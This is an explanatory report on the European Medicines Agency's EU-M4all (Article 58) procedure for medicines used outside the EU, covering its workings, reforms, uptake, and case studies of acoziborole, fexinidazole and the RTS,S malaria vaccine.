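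Brennan notes that Article 58 provided a way around the EU rule on unmarketed products, so the developer of a tropical disease vaccine could get a full European review without having to sell the vaccine in Europe.

### Which medicines qualify

The procedure covers medicines that prevent or treat diseases of major public health interest. Eligible products include vaccines for routine childhood immunisation or emergency stockpiles, and medicines for HIV, malaria, tuberculosis, sleeping sickness, leishmaniasis and other diseases that WHO has made a priority. EMA's *Medicines for use outside the European Union* also includes medicines for mothers and newborn babies. Generic copies, combinations of known drugs and new forms of a medicine already licensed in Europe can qualify, as well as new medicines.

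The EMA describes the procedure as mainly for low- and middle-income countries, but Article 58 does not mention income. EFPIA, the European drug industry's federation, pointed this out in a consultation (EMA, *Overview of comments received on 'Public guidance'*, 2021). The agency agreed that its guidance should not exclude other countries.

### The eligibility request

A company first asks the EMA whether its product qualifies. The EMA (2026) explains this step and the later ones in procedural advice that it last revised on 18 August. The request is free and includes:

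- the case for eligibility, preferably with data on how common and harmful the disease is and a summary of any evidence on the product
- a list of the countries where the company intends to sell it
- a statement that the company does not intend to market it in the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein)
- draft product information or a product profile
- reasons for a faster review, if the company wants one.

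The EMA consults WHO on the request. The Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use (CHMP), which also assesses medicines for European licences, takes WHO's position into account when it decides, and gives reasons if it refuses. If more than three years pass before the company applies, the EMA may ask for a new request. The company should also submit a new one if the disease has changed substantially or other treatments have appeared.

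About seven months before applying, the company tells the EMA when it plans to submit. The CHMP then appoints a rapporteur and a co-rapporteur, who lead the assessment. The Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee, which specialises in the safety of medicines in use, appoints its own rapporteur to assess the company's risk management plan. WHO nominates outside experts and observers during the same period.

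The company can ask for scientific advice while it is still planning its trials. A standard request takes 40 days, or 70 if the EMA needs to meet the company. Experts from WHO and from regulators in the target countries may take part. For example, an African regulator could have objected to excluding HIV-positive patients from the rifapentine trial while the developer could still change it.

The application is much the same as for a European licence, but the EMA drops some requirements that serve European purposes. The company does not need to agree a plan for studies in children or choose a brand name, and it submits the product information only in English. Since children will take most of the medicines that come through EU-M4all, the EMA gives free advice on paediatric questions.

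### From day 1 to day 210

The standard assessment follows the EMA's timetable for European licences.

| Day | What happens | Involvement of outside experts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The assessment starts | The company sends them part of the dossier |
| 80 | The rapporteurs circulate their first reports | They review the reports |
| 100 | Comments are due | They can comment |
| 120 | The CHMP adopts its questions and stops the clock | They receive the questions |
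| 121 | The company answers and the clock restarts | The company sends them its answers |
| 157 | The rapporteurs report on the answers | They receive the report |
| 170 | Comments are due | They can comment |
| 180 | The CHMP lists any remaining issues | They may attend the discussion |
| 200 | Comments on the latest report are due | They can comment |
| By 210 | The CHMP adopts its opinion | They have no vote |

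The 210 days do not include the time the company spends answering questions, so the whole process takes longer. A company with a gap in its data may need months to fill it.

By day 120 the CHMP also decides whether it needs inspections of factories, laboratories or trial sites. It applies the same principles as for a European licence, and an authority from the European Economic Area inspects factories even in India or South Africa. Trials must meet international standards of good clinical practice wherever they take place.

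An accelerated assessment takes 150 days or less and is open to medicines of major public health interest, especially new treatments for unmet needs. EMA's *Obtaining and maintaining a scientific opinion on a medicine* explains that the company must justify its request by the target countries' needs rather than the EU's. A sleeping sickness drug could therefore qualify even though the disease is not a European health problem.

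A company that disagrees with the opinion can ask the CHMP to re-examine it. The company has 15 days from receiving the opinion to make the request and 60 days from receiving it to submit its grounds. The committee then has another 60 days to adopt a final opinion.

### What outside experts may do

Experts from WHO and from the target countries review the rapporteurs' reports. They can send written comments, and the EMA may ask for their specialist advice at CHMP and other meetings. Observers can attend the meetings and may speak if the EMA invites them to. WHO nominates the target-country experts and the observers, and all experts must meet the EMA's rules on confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Neither experts nor observers can vote at the CHMP.

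The outside experts also see less of the application than the rapporteurs. At the start, the company sends them modules 1 and 2 of the dossier, which contain administrative information and summaries. The other three modules contain the full data on manufacturing, laboratory work and clinical trials. The experts later receive the company's answers and the EMA's reports, but they depend heavily on the rapporteurs' reading of the underlying evidence.

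This arrangement works better for an expert who can tell the committee how a disease behaves locally or what a rural clinic can store than for someone who wants to check the trial analysis independently. The EMA does not promise that every target country will take part. It says that experts and observers "can be involved", and their tasks depend on the product and their expertise. In the 2021 consultation, the Wellcome Trust, a British medical research charity, called their participation critical and asked for more of it.

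The lack of a vote is a smaller weakness because the opinion isn't binding. National regulators still decide whether to license the medicine, so an expert whose objection fails at the CHMP can raise it again in their own country. But a positive opinion can help a medicine get onto WHO's list and into other countries, and a regulator with few assessors may find it hard to argue against a finished European review.

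### Judging a medicine for the people who will take it

The EMA says that it holds these medicines to the same standards as medicines for Europe and tailors its assessment of benefits and risks to the intended population. These claims are compatible because the committee can require equally good evidence of quality, safety and efficacy and still reach a different conclusion for a different population.

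In a case like RotaShield's, the CHMP could weigh the bowel obstructions against rotavirus deaths in Africa, provided the company had evidence from African children.

The company also has to submit a risk management plan, which describes the medicine's known risks, what remains uncertain, and how the company will monitor and reduce the risks. The European requirements apply, but the company has to adapt the plan to patients and health services in the target countries. It can omit some parts if it justifies leaving them out.

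Suppose a drug sometimes damages the liver. A European plan for managing that risk might rely on regular blood tests, but many districts where the drug is needed may have no laboratory. The company might have to train nurses to recognise early symptoms, or restrict the drug to hospitals that can do the tests. Restricting it is safer for those who get the drug but keeps it from people who live far from such a hospital. This choice can change the benefit-risk balance, so the CHMP needs to know what local services can do.

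### Conditional opinions

Sometimes the CHMP can recommend a medicine before the company has comprehensive clinical data. The EMA borrowed this conditional opinion from its rules for European licences. It is available for seriously debilitating or life-threatening diseases, emergencies and medicines for rare diseases, subject to four tests:

- The benefits outweigh the risks on the evidence so far.
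- The company is likely to be able to provide the missing data later.
- The medicine meets an unmet medical need.
- The benefit of having it immediately outweighs the risk of acting on incomplete data.

The company proposes the further studies and a timetable, which become obligations attached to the opinion. If the company can never obtain comprehensive data, the CHMP can instead give an opinion under exceptional circumstances. The disease may be too rare, science may not yet allow the necessary studies, or collecting the data may be unethical.

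Both kinds of opinion depend on what happens after patients start taking the medicine. Simpson, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2020), in *Navigating facilitated regulatory pathways during a disease X pandemic*, point out that low-income countries often lack the systems to collect further data and monitor safety. They were discussing American and European early approvals in general, but the problem is more serious here because EU-M4all medicines are meant for such countries. Health services there may be the least able to detect a mistake, even though their patients may have the most to gain from an early opinion.

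### The legal effect of an opinion

The EMA sends an EU-M4all opinion to the company and to WHO. The European Commission does not then issue a licence or any other decision, and the company gains no right to sell the medicine in the EU.

The company also gets no data protection, which comes with a European licence and stops competitors from relying on the original company's data for a set period. It does not get the market exclusivity that the EU gives to medicines for rare diseases either. An opinion therefore offers few commercial rewards in itself, and its value depends on whether other bodies use it.

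The EMA gives national regulators more to work with than the bare fact of a foreign approval. Within two months it publishes an assessment report without commercially confidential material, together with the product information and a summary for the public. It also publishes a report when an application is refused or withdrawn. The company can share the CHMP's assessment and inspection reports with regulators outside the EU.

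Some regulators still want a certificate. For a medicine with an EU-M4all opinion, the EMA issues one within ten working days, or two if the request is urgent. For vaccines and some other biological products, the CHMP can also recommend that an independent laboratory test each batch. If a European laboratory tests the batch, it should finish within 60 days, and the company can pass the resulting certificate to national regulators.

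WHO can add the medicine to its prequalification list through an "alternative listing procedure". According to the August 2026 advice, the prequalification programme does no further review, but the EMA's step-by-step guidance describes a streamlined assessment. Either way, WHO does not repeat the full scientific review. It may also consider an innovative medicine for its treatment guidelines or immunisation programme if the evidence is strong enough.

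The EMA's assessment does not replace a national licence. National regulators "take the decision on whether or not to use the medicine", according to EMA's *Medicines for use outside the EU*.

### Fees

The EMA charges the same fees for an EU-M4all medicine as for a European licence. They cover work before submission, the assessment, inspections, major changes and certificates. The agency does not charge annual fees for these medicines or fees for assessing their periodic safety reports.

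The EMA's Executive Director can waive some or all of a fee in exceptional cases. Small and medium-sized companies can also get reductions, but a company outside the European Economic Area has to work through a small company based inside it.

The full fee may be reasonable for a full review, but the opinion is worth less to the company than a European licence. A charity or small developer may find the fee hard to justify when the patients are poor and the opinion brings no protected European market. A waiver can solve the problem for an individual product, but it is discretionary, so the developer cannot count on it when budgeting several years earlier.

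### Keeping an opinion current

An EU-M4all opinion remains valid unless the EMA announces otherwise. The company does not have to renew it after five years but must keep it up to date. For example, if the company changes the factory, the manufacturing process or the product information, it submits the change to the EMA, which assesses it with WHO under the categories used for European licences.

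The company must also report serious side effects, look for new safety problems in its own data and the scientific literature, and submit periodic safety reports. It must tell the EMA at once about anything that could change the benefit-risk balance. If a defect could lead to a recall or a serious restriction of supply, the company must inform the EMA and the regulators in the countries that license the product.

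These duties come on top of each country's own rules. In 2009, when few companies had used the procedure, Brennan asked who would be responsible for monitoring a medicine after it reached the market. The duties partly answer that question by requiring the company to monitor the medicine and report to both the EMA and the national regulators. It remains uncertain whether an understaffed clinic will notice a side effect and report it.

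The CHMP can revise an opinion on its own initiative, after consulting WHO, if new evidence affects the benefit-risk balance. The EMA has not granted a licence that it could suspend, so each national regulator has to decide whether to restrict the medicine or take it off the market.

In 2021 EFPIA disputed the duty to keep opinions current, arguing that Article 58 contains no such requirement and that updating should be voluntary unless the EMA, WHO, the target countries and the company had agreed on it. The EMA rejected this and applied the duty "by analogy" with European licences. Its position makes sense for countries that rely on the opinion, because an assessment of an old manufacturing process may be of little use in judging the vials they now receive. EFPIA's objection is also serious, because companies may have to report every change to the EMA and then again to each national regulator.

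A company that no longer wants to maintain the EMA's opinion on its medicine has to explain why and list the countries where the medicine is licensed or on sale. It also has to estimate how much stock remains and describe how it will inform health authorities and the public. National regulators need this warning because the EMA will stop following a medicine that patients in their countries may still be taking.

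### Applying for an EU licence at the same time

A company whose medicine is useful both in Europe and elsewhere can apply for a European licence and an EU-M4all opinion in parallel if the active substance is identical and the intended uses are comparable. The products can differ in form, storage conditions or the way patients take them, if the EMA agrees beforehand that it can assess them together. For instance, a heat-tolerant version might suit clinics without refrigerators.

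The same rapporteurs handle both applications. They write a single report during the assessment and send a joint list of questions, which saves work on the parts the applications share. At the end, the CHMP issues two assessment reports and two opinions, so it can support different conditions of use in Europe and in the target countries.

The company still has to submit two complete dossiers and cannot refer from one to the other, even where they are identical. It also has to submit separate safety reports afterwards, because those for EU-M4all must cover how many people take the medicine in the target countries and what side effects they have. EFPIA asked for cross-references and a single safety report. The EMA had some sympathy with the request for cross-references but refused it because of the possible effects of a legal challenge to a combined outcome.

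The Global Accelerator for Paediatric Formulations, a network that promotes better medicines for children, also complained about the cost, warning that two full fees could be prohibitive. EFPIA proposed one full fee and one reduced fee. The EMA referred both organisations to its existing fee waivers.

EFPIA also doubted that the second application was worth making, since a company could get an ordinary European licence and show it to countries that rely on the EMA. An ordinary licence is often the simpler choice for a product whose risks and benefits are similar everywhere. The EMA answered that an EU-M4all opinion takes account of local patients and conditions. The review of an ordinary application can do some of this too. WHO staff cited Ebola vaccines, for which the EMA involved regulators from poorer countries in a standard European assessment.

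Article 58 covers medicines intended exclusively for markets outside the EU, so parallel applications fit awkwardly with its wording. When the paediatric network asked how they could work, the EMA replied that companies had already been able to hold both a European licence and an EU-M4all opinion. The EMA treats the two as separate procedures with their own requirements.

### The new EU medicines law

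The EU is replacing Regulation 726/2004. The Council adopted the new legislation on 28 September 2026, according to Mondaq's *A New Era For EU Pharma* (2026). Parliament gave final approval on 25 November, as CaleaEuropeana.ro reported in *Reformă istorică în sectorul farmaceutic european* (2026). The regulation still had to be signed and published, and would enter into force 20 days later, according to cursdeguvernare.ro's *Noi norme europene pentru industria pharma*.

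The Commission's 2023 proposal would repeal Regulation 726/2004, which contains Article 58, according to the full title given in the Northern Ireland Assembly's *COM/2023/193 Proposal for a Regulation laying down Union procedures*. The EMA therefore needs a corresponding provision in the new regulation to keep giving opinions on the same legal footing. The title does not show whether that provision keeps Article 58's wording, including the word "exclusively" and the role of WHO. The agency's August 2026 advice still cites Article 58 as the legal basis.

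In *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation*, written before the final votes, EMA expects a transition period until 2028, which should give companies some time to adjust.

The reform also changes the European procedure that EU-M4all is modelled on. Debrecen Sun's *EMA welcomes political agreement on new EU pharmaceutical legislation* (2025) reports that the standard assessment time will fall from 210 to 180 days and the number of scientific committees for human medicines from five to two. Both committees that assess EU-M4all applications will remain. If the EMA continues to copy its European timetable, reviews for other countries should get shorter too. Outside experts would then have less time to comment, unless the agency protected the time set aside for them.

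### Swiss and American alternatives

Switzerland's regulator, Swissmedic, offers a similar review called Marketing Authorisation for Global Health Products, in which it works with WHO and regulators from the countries where patients will use the medicine. Simpson and colleagues, who worked at the Gates Foundation, explain that a successful product receives a Swiss licence even if nobody will use it in Switzerland. The EMA can certify its opinion but cannot turn it into a licence, so the Swiss procedure could help in a country that requires proof of a licence elsewhere.

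The FDA also grants full licences to some vaccines that few Americans need. By 2008, it had licensed vaccines against typhoid and Japanese encephalitis, partly for soldiers and travellers. In guidance that year, it confirmed that it could license vaccines for diseases not found in the United States and rely on trials conducted abroad. The legal route is the same as for any American vaccine. Brennan reports that some of these vaccines might also qualify for accelerated approval, or for orphan status, which removes the application fee.

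Since 2007, under US law, a company that wins approval for a qualifying tropical disease product can receive a voucher for a faster FDA review of another product. The company can sell the voucher or use it to bring a profitable drug to market several months earlier. An EU-M4all opinion brings no comparable commercial reward.

Unlike EU-M4all, the FDA's route has no built-in role for regulators from the target countries, and the 2008 guidance did not settle how the agency would judge a vaccine for a foreign population. Brennan asked how the agency would label a children's malaria vaccine that was not meant for American children. He also wondered whether developing countries would worry that the FDA might apply a different standard to vaccines that Americans would rarely use.

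## How often the EMA procedure has been used, 2004 to 2026

Companies were slow to use the EMA's procedure. Moran and colleagues counted four applications between its introduction in 2004 and early 2011. The FDA had authorised 100 HIV products for PEPFAR by June 2009, though most were copies of known drugs.

Three of the four applications were probably for HIV drugs: Aluvia (lopinavir with ritonavir), lamivudine, and lamivudine with zidovudine. All three received positive opinions. The fourth was probably Globorix, a GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) vaccine for infants against diphtheria, tetanus, whooping cough, hepatitis B and two kinds of bacteria that cause meningitis. GSK told the EMA on 11 October 2007 that it was withdrawing the application, according to the EMA's *Questions and answers on the withdrawal of the application* (2007). The EMA therefore never gave an opinion on Globorix, but it still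 lists the product and seems to include it in some of its totals.

### Why companies stayed away

Moran and colleagues blamed the small number of applications on a lack of incentives. An opinion brought no European licence, market exclusivity or tax relief, and it did not formally speed up WHO prequalification. A company could pay the full fee, pass a full European review and then wait again before United Nations agencies would buy the product. The length of the review does not seem to have been the problem. Moran and colleagues put the average at 2.5 months, although the figure means little with so few applications.

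There were also few suitable products, and better rewards could not have attracted applications for drugs that nobody was developing. In *Drugs for neglected tropical diseases*, Al-Obaidi, Krome and colleagues (2022) report that only five of the 850 new therapeutics registered in the United States and the EU between 2000 and 2011 were for neglected tropical diseases, and that all five were existing drugs with a new use or formulation. The EMA's procedure also covers other diseases, so its pool of possible applicants was larger than these figures suggest.

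### The review of 2015

In April 2015 the EMA and the European Commission's health department began a review of the procedure with the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, which chose and paid the consultants who carried it out. The consultants held 48 interviews with companies that had used the procedure, companies that had decided against it, regulators outside the EU, non-governmental organisations and major buyers of medicines.

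EMA's *Improving the perception and use of the Article 58 procedure* (2015) called use of the procedure in its first decade "disappointing", as only eight products had completed it. The consultants counted seven because they finished their study before the opinion on the malaria vaccine RTS,S (Mosquirix).

Companies that had been through the procedure valued the scientific advice and the rigour of the assessment. The few national regulators who had observed a review said they had learned a great deal. The consultants identified five barriers to wider use:

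- Manufacturers doubted the benefits and saw few successful examples.
- Many found the fees burdensome or prohibitive, especially the annual ones.
- Many national regulators had not heard of the procedure, or thought it a lower-grade review because it did not lead to a European licence.
- Regulators who accepted an opinion still took as long over their own decision as they did after any other strict agency's approval.
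- The EMA and WHO coordinated poorly, including on later changes to a product and on safety monitoring.

The fourth barrier matters most to patients because the procedure exists to get medicines to them sooner. The third is odd because the standards are the same, though a regulator that usually asks for proof of a foreign licence might take the lack of one as a bad sign.

A better procedure would have solved only part of the problem, because most of the seven products had also sold poorly for reasons unrelated to the regulatory route. In *Article 58*, the journalist Brennan (2016) quotes the consultants' finding that poor recognition by national regulators had hampered over 60 per cent of the products, or at least five.

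These findings rest largely on what interviewees said. When EMA (2015) published the consultants' slides, it warned that the agency and its partners had not necessarily verified everything in them.

### What the EMA changed

The consultants recommended a new name, and the agency adopted one in September 2017. The consultants also wanted regulators from the target countries to advise companies while trials were still being planned, and this is now part of the procedure. In the presentation *Understanding EU-M4all*, Harvey (2025), the EMA's head of international affairs, says that companies are asked to propose countries where they are running trials or plan to sell the product.

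The EMA also took up a longer-term proposal to allow parallel applications for a European licence and an EU-M4all opinion, and issued guidance on them, as Citeline's *EMA Explains Procedure For Parallel Review Of Drugs* reported. The agency no longer charges the annual fees that companies had complained about. WHO can add a medicine to its prequalification list without repeating the full review.

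The procedure does not include the consultants' more expensive ideas: access to the benefits of orphan status and possibly a priority review voucher like the American one.

The EMA also asked African regulators what they needed. At a workshop in Malta in March 2017, the Ghanaian regulator Mercy Acquaye explained that her agency read the EMA's public assessment report and then checked only the administrative part of the company's dossier, so it did not have to repeat the scientific assessment (EMA, 2017).

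Other participants found the EMA's reports less useful, saying they lacked the detail needed to deal with country-specific issues. They said some regulators could not do a shortened review because the section on manufacturing quality contained too little information. They also questioned whether one benefit-risk assessment could apply to all African countries, whose conditions vary widely. The workshop agreed that each national regulator would have to judge this for itself. Visas and travel money were also an obstacle for experts from target countries who wanted to attend the EMA's meetings, then held in London.

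Recognition of EMA opinions has improved in at least one region, West Africa. Medicines with a positive EMA opinion are eligible for the region's 15-country joint review, according to Miletic, Adam and colleagues (2023) in *What makes joint assessment procedures attractive to the innovative industry*.

### The positive opinions

The EMA's data file of 3 September 2026 has 19 entries. Without Globorix, that leaves 18 medicines with a positive opinion.

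| Year | Medicine | Disease or use | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| By about 2010 | Lamivudine | HIV | Apparently withdrawn or surrendered by November 2025 |
| By about 2010 | Lamivudine/zidovudine | HIV | Apparently withdrawn or surrendered by November 2025 |
| 2006 | Aluvia | HIV | In force |
| 2012 | Pyramax | Malaria | In force; product information since revised |
| 2012 | Hexaxim | Six childhood infections | Withdrawn |
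| 2013 | Tritanrix HB | Four childhood infections | Withdrawn; GSK decided to end production |
| 2014 | Hemoprostol | Bleeding after childbirth | Withdrawn |
| 2015 | Mosquirix (RTS,S) | Malaria and hepatitis B | In force |
| 2016 | Umbipro | Infection of the umbilical cord in newborns | Withdrawn |
| 2018 | Fexinidazole | Sleeping sickness | In force; now covers both forms of the disease |
| 2020 | Dapivirine ring | HIV prevention | In force |
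| 2022 | Actrapid | Diabetes | In force |
| 2022 | Insulatard | Diabetes | In force |
| 2022 | Takeda's dengue vaccine | Dengue | In force |
| 2023 | Arpraziquantel | Schistosomiasis in young children | In force |
| 2025 | Ivermectin/albendazole | Intestinal worms and lymphatic filariasis | In force |
| 2025 | Lenacapavir | HIV prevention | In force |
| 2026 | Acoziborole | Sleeping sickness | In force; safety study required |

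The EMA gave only three positive opinions between 2016 and 2021, so the review did not lead to a quick increase. It has given seven more since 2022. Some of these may be a delayed effect of the changes, since a developer that chose the procedure in 2016 might have needed years to be ready to apply. The consultants had counted up to 30 possible candidates in development in 2015. The EMA has given ten positive opinions since then, including two for insulins, which were not new drugs.

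An opinion can be withdrawn for reasons other than safety. EMA's *Tritanrix HB Withdrawal of the scientific opinion under Article 58* attributes the vaccine's withdrawal to commercial considerations. GSK told the agency in March 2014, three months after the positive opinion, that it would stop making the vaccine. National regulators may have had little time to use the assessment.

The EMA's opinion on Pyramax, a malaria drug from the Korean company Shin Poong, has lasted longer. The agency gave it in February 2012 (Brennan's article gives the year as 2014), and by April 2016 ten countries in Africa and South-East Asia had approved the drug. The EMA has since revised the product information, most recently through a procedure coded as a major change. The opinion now covers tablets for patients who weigh at least 20 kilograms and granules for children from 5 kilograms. The granules seem to be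 the children's malaria drug discussed in IP-Watch's *EU eyes revamp of policy to speed drug approvals in developing countries* (2016). A spokesperson for the Medicines for Malaria Venture, the non-profit organisation behind the drug, said in the article that WHO's involvement in the EMA's assessment had made prequalification quicker.

Arpraziquantel meets another need that the European market is unlikely to fill. It treats schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, in children from three months to six years old. Treatment campaigns have often had to give young children tablets made for older patients. Al-Obaidi and colleagues cite reports that 1 to 3 per cent of children aged three or under choked on tablets during deworming campaigns. Health workers can crush the tablets, but this may lose some of the dose, and the body absorbs less of certain drugs when they are crushed.

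### How many national approvals followed

For years the EMA had no full record of whether national regulators acted on its opinions. One action point from the 2017 workshop was to find a better way to trace which countries had approved the medicines.

The first study to count the approvals appeared in the *Expert Review of Clinical Pharmacology* in 2020. It covered all ten positive opinions up to then. The researchers asked the eight companies and other sponsors responsible for the medicines to list the approvals granted on the basis of the opinions. They counted 138 approvals in 90 countries. Of the approvals, 75 were in Africa, and the rest were in Latin America, the Middle East, South-East Asia, Central Asia and European countries outside the EU.

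A count of approvals is not enough to show the procedure's "public health impact", although EMA's *Medicines assessed under the 'EU-M4all' procedure* calls this article a review of that impact. A licensed medicine may never reach a clinic, and the count gives every medicine the same weight, however many people it treats.

The study also had no comparison group. Some countries might have approved Aluvia or Hexaxim without the EMA's opinion, based on another agency's review or WHO prequalification. To estimate what the opinion added, researchers would need to compare medicines that had one with similar medicines that took another route, looking at how many countries approved each group and how quickly. The sponsors' lists are also limited because a sponsor may not know how much an opinion influenced a regulator's decision.

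The closest thing to a comparison is a pilot that WHO and the EMA started at the end of 2014, in which WHO gave the EMA's confidential reports to national regulators. According to the EMA's workshop report, the time to a national decision fell from more than two years to between three and twelve months. But by March 2017 the pilot had covered only four medicines, and only one of them had an opinion for use outside the EU, so the result is better evidence for sharing full reports than for the opinion itself.

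Licensing can be slow even after a shared review. In East Africa, where several countries assess medicines jointly, Miletic and colleagues found that the national step afterwards took as little as 60 days in some countries and more than 900 days in some cases, compared with an official limit of 90 days.

The EMA gives slightly higher figures for 2004 to 2020: 12 positive opinions, 142 authorisations and 91 countries. The dapivirine ring, which received its opinion in July 2020, accounts for one of the two extra opinions. The EMA's data file lists only 11 positive opinions from those years, so the agency may have counted Globorix by mistake. The four extra authorisations and the extra country probably reflect approvals after the study.

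In November 2025 Harvey reported 18 medicines with an opinion, seven of them withdrawn or surrendered, and about 400 authorisations in more than 115 countries. The data file again has one fewer, with 17 positive opinions up to that date. Adding Globorix would explain the difference. It would also bring withdrawals to seven, if the two lamivudine products are counted as withdrawn.

Authorisations nearly tripled in five years, while positive opinions rose from 11 to 17. Harvey does not break the authorisations down by medicine, so a few widely licensed products could account for much of the increase.

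### Two drugs for sleeping sickness

Almost no one in Europe has human African trypanosomiasis, or sleeping sickness. In parts of Africa, tsetse flies spread the parasite that causes it. In the first stage, people may have fever, headache and a rash. Later the parasite affects the nervous system, disturbing sleep and changing behaviour. The gambiense form is usually fatal without treatment. African countries now report fewer than 1,000 cases of it a year.

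The older treatments require injections or infusions in hospital. Before choosing a drug, doctors also have to draw spinal fluid by lumbar puncture to find out which stage the disease has reached. Hospital treatment and lumbar punctures are both hard to arrange in a remote district.

Fexinidazole, an oral drug for sleeping sickness, received a positive opinion in November 2018. When Moran and colleagues wrote about it in 2011, its developers had only submitted a clinical trial plan to regulators. The opinion now covers both stages of the disease in adults and in children aged six or older who weigh at least 20 kilograms. It also covers the rhodesiense form, which is caused by a related parasite.

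Acoziborole simplifies treatment further because patients take it only once and it works in both stages, so they need neither a lumbar puncture nor a hospital stay. The EMA adopted its positive opinion on 24 February 2026, according to both its data file and its *Assessment report for EU-M4All (Art 58) scientific opinion* (2026). The developers first received scientific advice from the agency in November 2015 and sought more in 2018 and 2019. The applicant was the French company Sanofi Winthrop Industrie.

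The evidence came mainly from one trial in the Democratic Republic of Congo and Guinea, described in EMA's *New single-dose oral treatment for human African trypanosomiasis (sleeping sickness)*. The researchers gave all 208 participants, aged 15 or over, a single dose and followed them for 18 months. Treatment succeeded in 159 of the 167 people with second-stage disease (95 per cent) and in all 41 people at an earlier stage.

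The trial had no control group. This matters less for a disease that is usually fatal, because few participants would have recovered without treatment, but it means the trial cannot show precisely how acoziborole compares with fexinidazole or the older drugs. The EMA accepted supporting data that the drug should behave the same way in adolescents, and its opinion covers patients aged 12 and over who weigh at least 40 kilograms. Younger children and patients with the rhodesiense form still need another drug.

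The opinion also excludes people with existing heart rhythm problems and warns against combining acoziborole with certain medicines, including some for HIV. Patients will receive a card explaining these risks. The Microbiologist reported that the opinion would support approval in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The regulator there will have to consider whether rural clinics can identify people at risk before they take the dose.

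The company must also study the drug's safety during the three months after treatment. A side effect that affects one patient in 1,000 had about a four in five chance of not appearing among 208 people. Even if every reported patient took acoziborole and joined the new study, doctors would expect fewer than one case of that side effect a year.

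## The RTS,S malaria vaccine, from EMA opinion to national use, 2015 to 2026

Malaria killed an estimated 438,000 people in 2015, most of them African children under five, according to WHO's *Malaria vaccine* (2016). In July 2015 the EMA gave a positive opinion on RTS,S, the first malaria vaccine to pass a regulatory review. GSK, which makes it under the name Mosquirix, had tested it in far more people than the main acoziborole trial enrolled. Even so, WHO did not recommend the vaccine for general use until October 2021.

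RTS,S prompts the immune system to attack *Plasmodium falciparum*, the deadliest malaria parasite, in the form that mosquitoes inject. The aim is to stop the parasite before it multiplies in the blood and makes the child ill. Some parasites get through, so vaccinated children can still catch malaria.

### The phase 3 trial

GSK, the non-profit PATH and a network of African research centres ran the main trial from 2009 to 2014 in Burkina Faso, Gabon, Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Mozambique and Tanzania. The 11 centres recruited between March 2009 and January 2011, according to *Modeling time-varying efficacy of RTS,S/AS01 malaria vaccine across trial settings*. They enrolled 8,922 children aged 5 to 17 months and 6,537 infants aged 6 to 12 weeks, according to *Safety profile of the RTS,S/AS01 malaria vaccine in infants and children*.

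The researchers randomly assigned each child to one of three equal groups. One group received four doses of RTS,S, another received three doses and then a different vaccine, and the control group received only vaccines against other diseases. The first three doses came a month apart and the fourth 18 months later.

Families in every group could use bednets and other ordinary protection, so the trial measured what the vaccine added to these measures. Many of the nets had holes, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report* (2015), so the vaccine might add less where prevention is better.

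Efficacy here means the percentage by which the vaccine lowered the rate of malaria compared with the control group. WHO's 2016 paper gives these results for the whole trial, in which half the older children had at least four years of follow-up and half the infants at least three:

| Age at first dose | Doses of RTS,S | Efficacy against all malaria | Efficacy against severe malaria |
|---|---|---|---|
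| 5 to 17 months | Three | 26% | None (−2%) |
| 5 to 17 months | Four | 39% | 32% |
| 6 to 12 weeks | Three | 18% | 16%, possibly chance |
| 6 to 12 weeks | Four | 27% | 21%, possibly chance |

Other analyses estimated four-dose efficacy against severe malaria in the older group at 29 to 35 per cent. *Assessing the safety, impact and effectiveness of RTS,S/AS01E malaria vaccine*, which describes the later follow-up studies, uses 29 per cent.

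### How quickly protection faded

Efficacy declined steeply over time, which the averages do not show. Among older children who had three doses, efficacy against all malaria was 68 per cent in the first six months. It fell to 39, 28, 14 and 13 per cent over the next four six-month periods, and was zero by the end of the trial. A fourth dose raised it, but only to 43 per cent, and it then declined in the same way.

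The figures for severe malaria were more worrying. Three doses cut it by 70 per cent in the first six months. From 18 months after the third dose, however, children without a fourth dose had more severe malaria than the control group, by an estimated 48 per cent over the following year and 74 per cent after that. Both estimates were based on few cases and were statistically compatible with no difference.

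Such a "rebound" is plausible because children in malarial areas build up immunity through repeated infection, starting with protection against severe disease. A vaccine that prevents infections for a year or two may delay this immunity until after the vaccine's protection has worn off. A smaller Kenyan study had also found more malaria among vaccinated children in later years. If the rebound was real, a child who missed the fourth dose could lose the earlier benefit against severe malaria.

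The vaccine still prevented many ordinary cases. *Malaria vaccines*, a history of the field, reports that it prevented 1,774 cases per 1,000 children on the four-dose schedule and 1,363 on the three-dose schedule. The numbers exceed 1,000 because a child can have malaria several times.

### Meningitis, cerebral malaria and deaths among girls

The vaccine's one established risk was convulsions caused by fever. In the older group, these occurred after about 1 in every 1,000 of the first three doses and 2.5 in every 1,000 fourth doses. The children recovered completely.

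Three other differences between the groups were harder to explain. Among the older children, meningitis developed in 11 who had four doses, 10 who had three and one in the control group. The causes of the meningitis varied, and many cases began months after vaccination. One site, in Lilongwe, Malawi, accounted for more than 40 per cent of the cases across both age groups, with no sign of an outbreak. Infants showed no clear imbalance. These findings suggested that the imbalance among older children was due to chance, although nobody could explain why the control group had so little meningitis.

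Cerebral malaria, in which the parasite causes coma, occurred in 19 older children given four doses, 24 given three and 10 in the control group. The vaccinated children had about twice the control group's rate. The researchers counted these cases after the trial by looking for severe malaria with a low score on a coma scale. In its safety discussion, however, the EMA describes cerebral malaria as more common in the control groups. Different definitions may explain the disagreement.

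Finally, 2.4 per cent of vaccinated girls died during the trial, compared with 1.3 per cent of girls in the control group. The researchers made this comparison only afterwards too, and anyone who compares enough subgroups will find some differences by chance. The vaccinated girls' death rate might also have looked high because few girls in the control group died. But a real effect of that size would mean 11 extra deaths for every 1,000 girls vaccinated. The trial provided no evidence of lives saved to weigh against this possible harm, because too few children in any group died of malaria to show an effect.

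### How the EMA weighed a modest benefit

GSK took scientific advice from the CHMP, the EMA's committee for human medicines, six times between 2007 and 2012. It applied in June 2014. Inspectors visited trial sites in Gabon, Tanzania and Malawi, and GSK spent four months answering the committee's first questions. On 23 July 2015, exactly a year after the assessment started, the CHMP agreed by consensus that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks for children aged 6 weeks to 17 months.

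RTS,S prevents two in five malaria cases. The CHMP and the vaccine experts it consulted gave more weight to how often African children get malaria than to this low efficacy. The disease killed an estimated 462,000 African children under five in 2012. The experts judged that even low efficacy could make a substantial difference where transmission was moderate or high.

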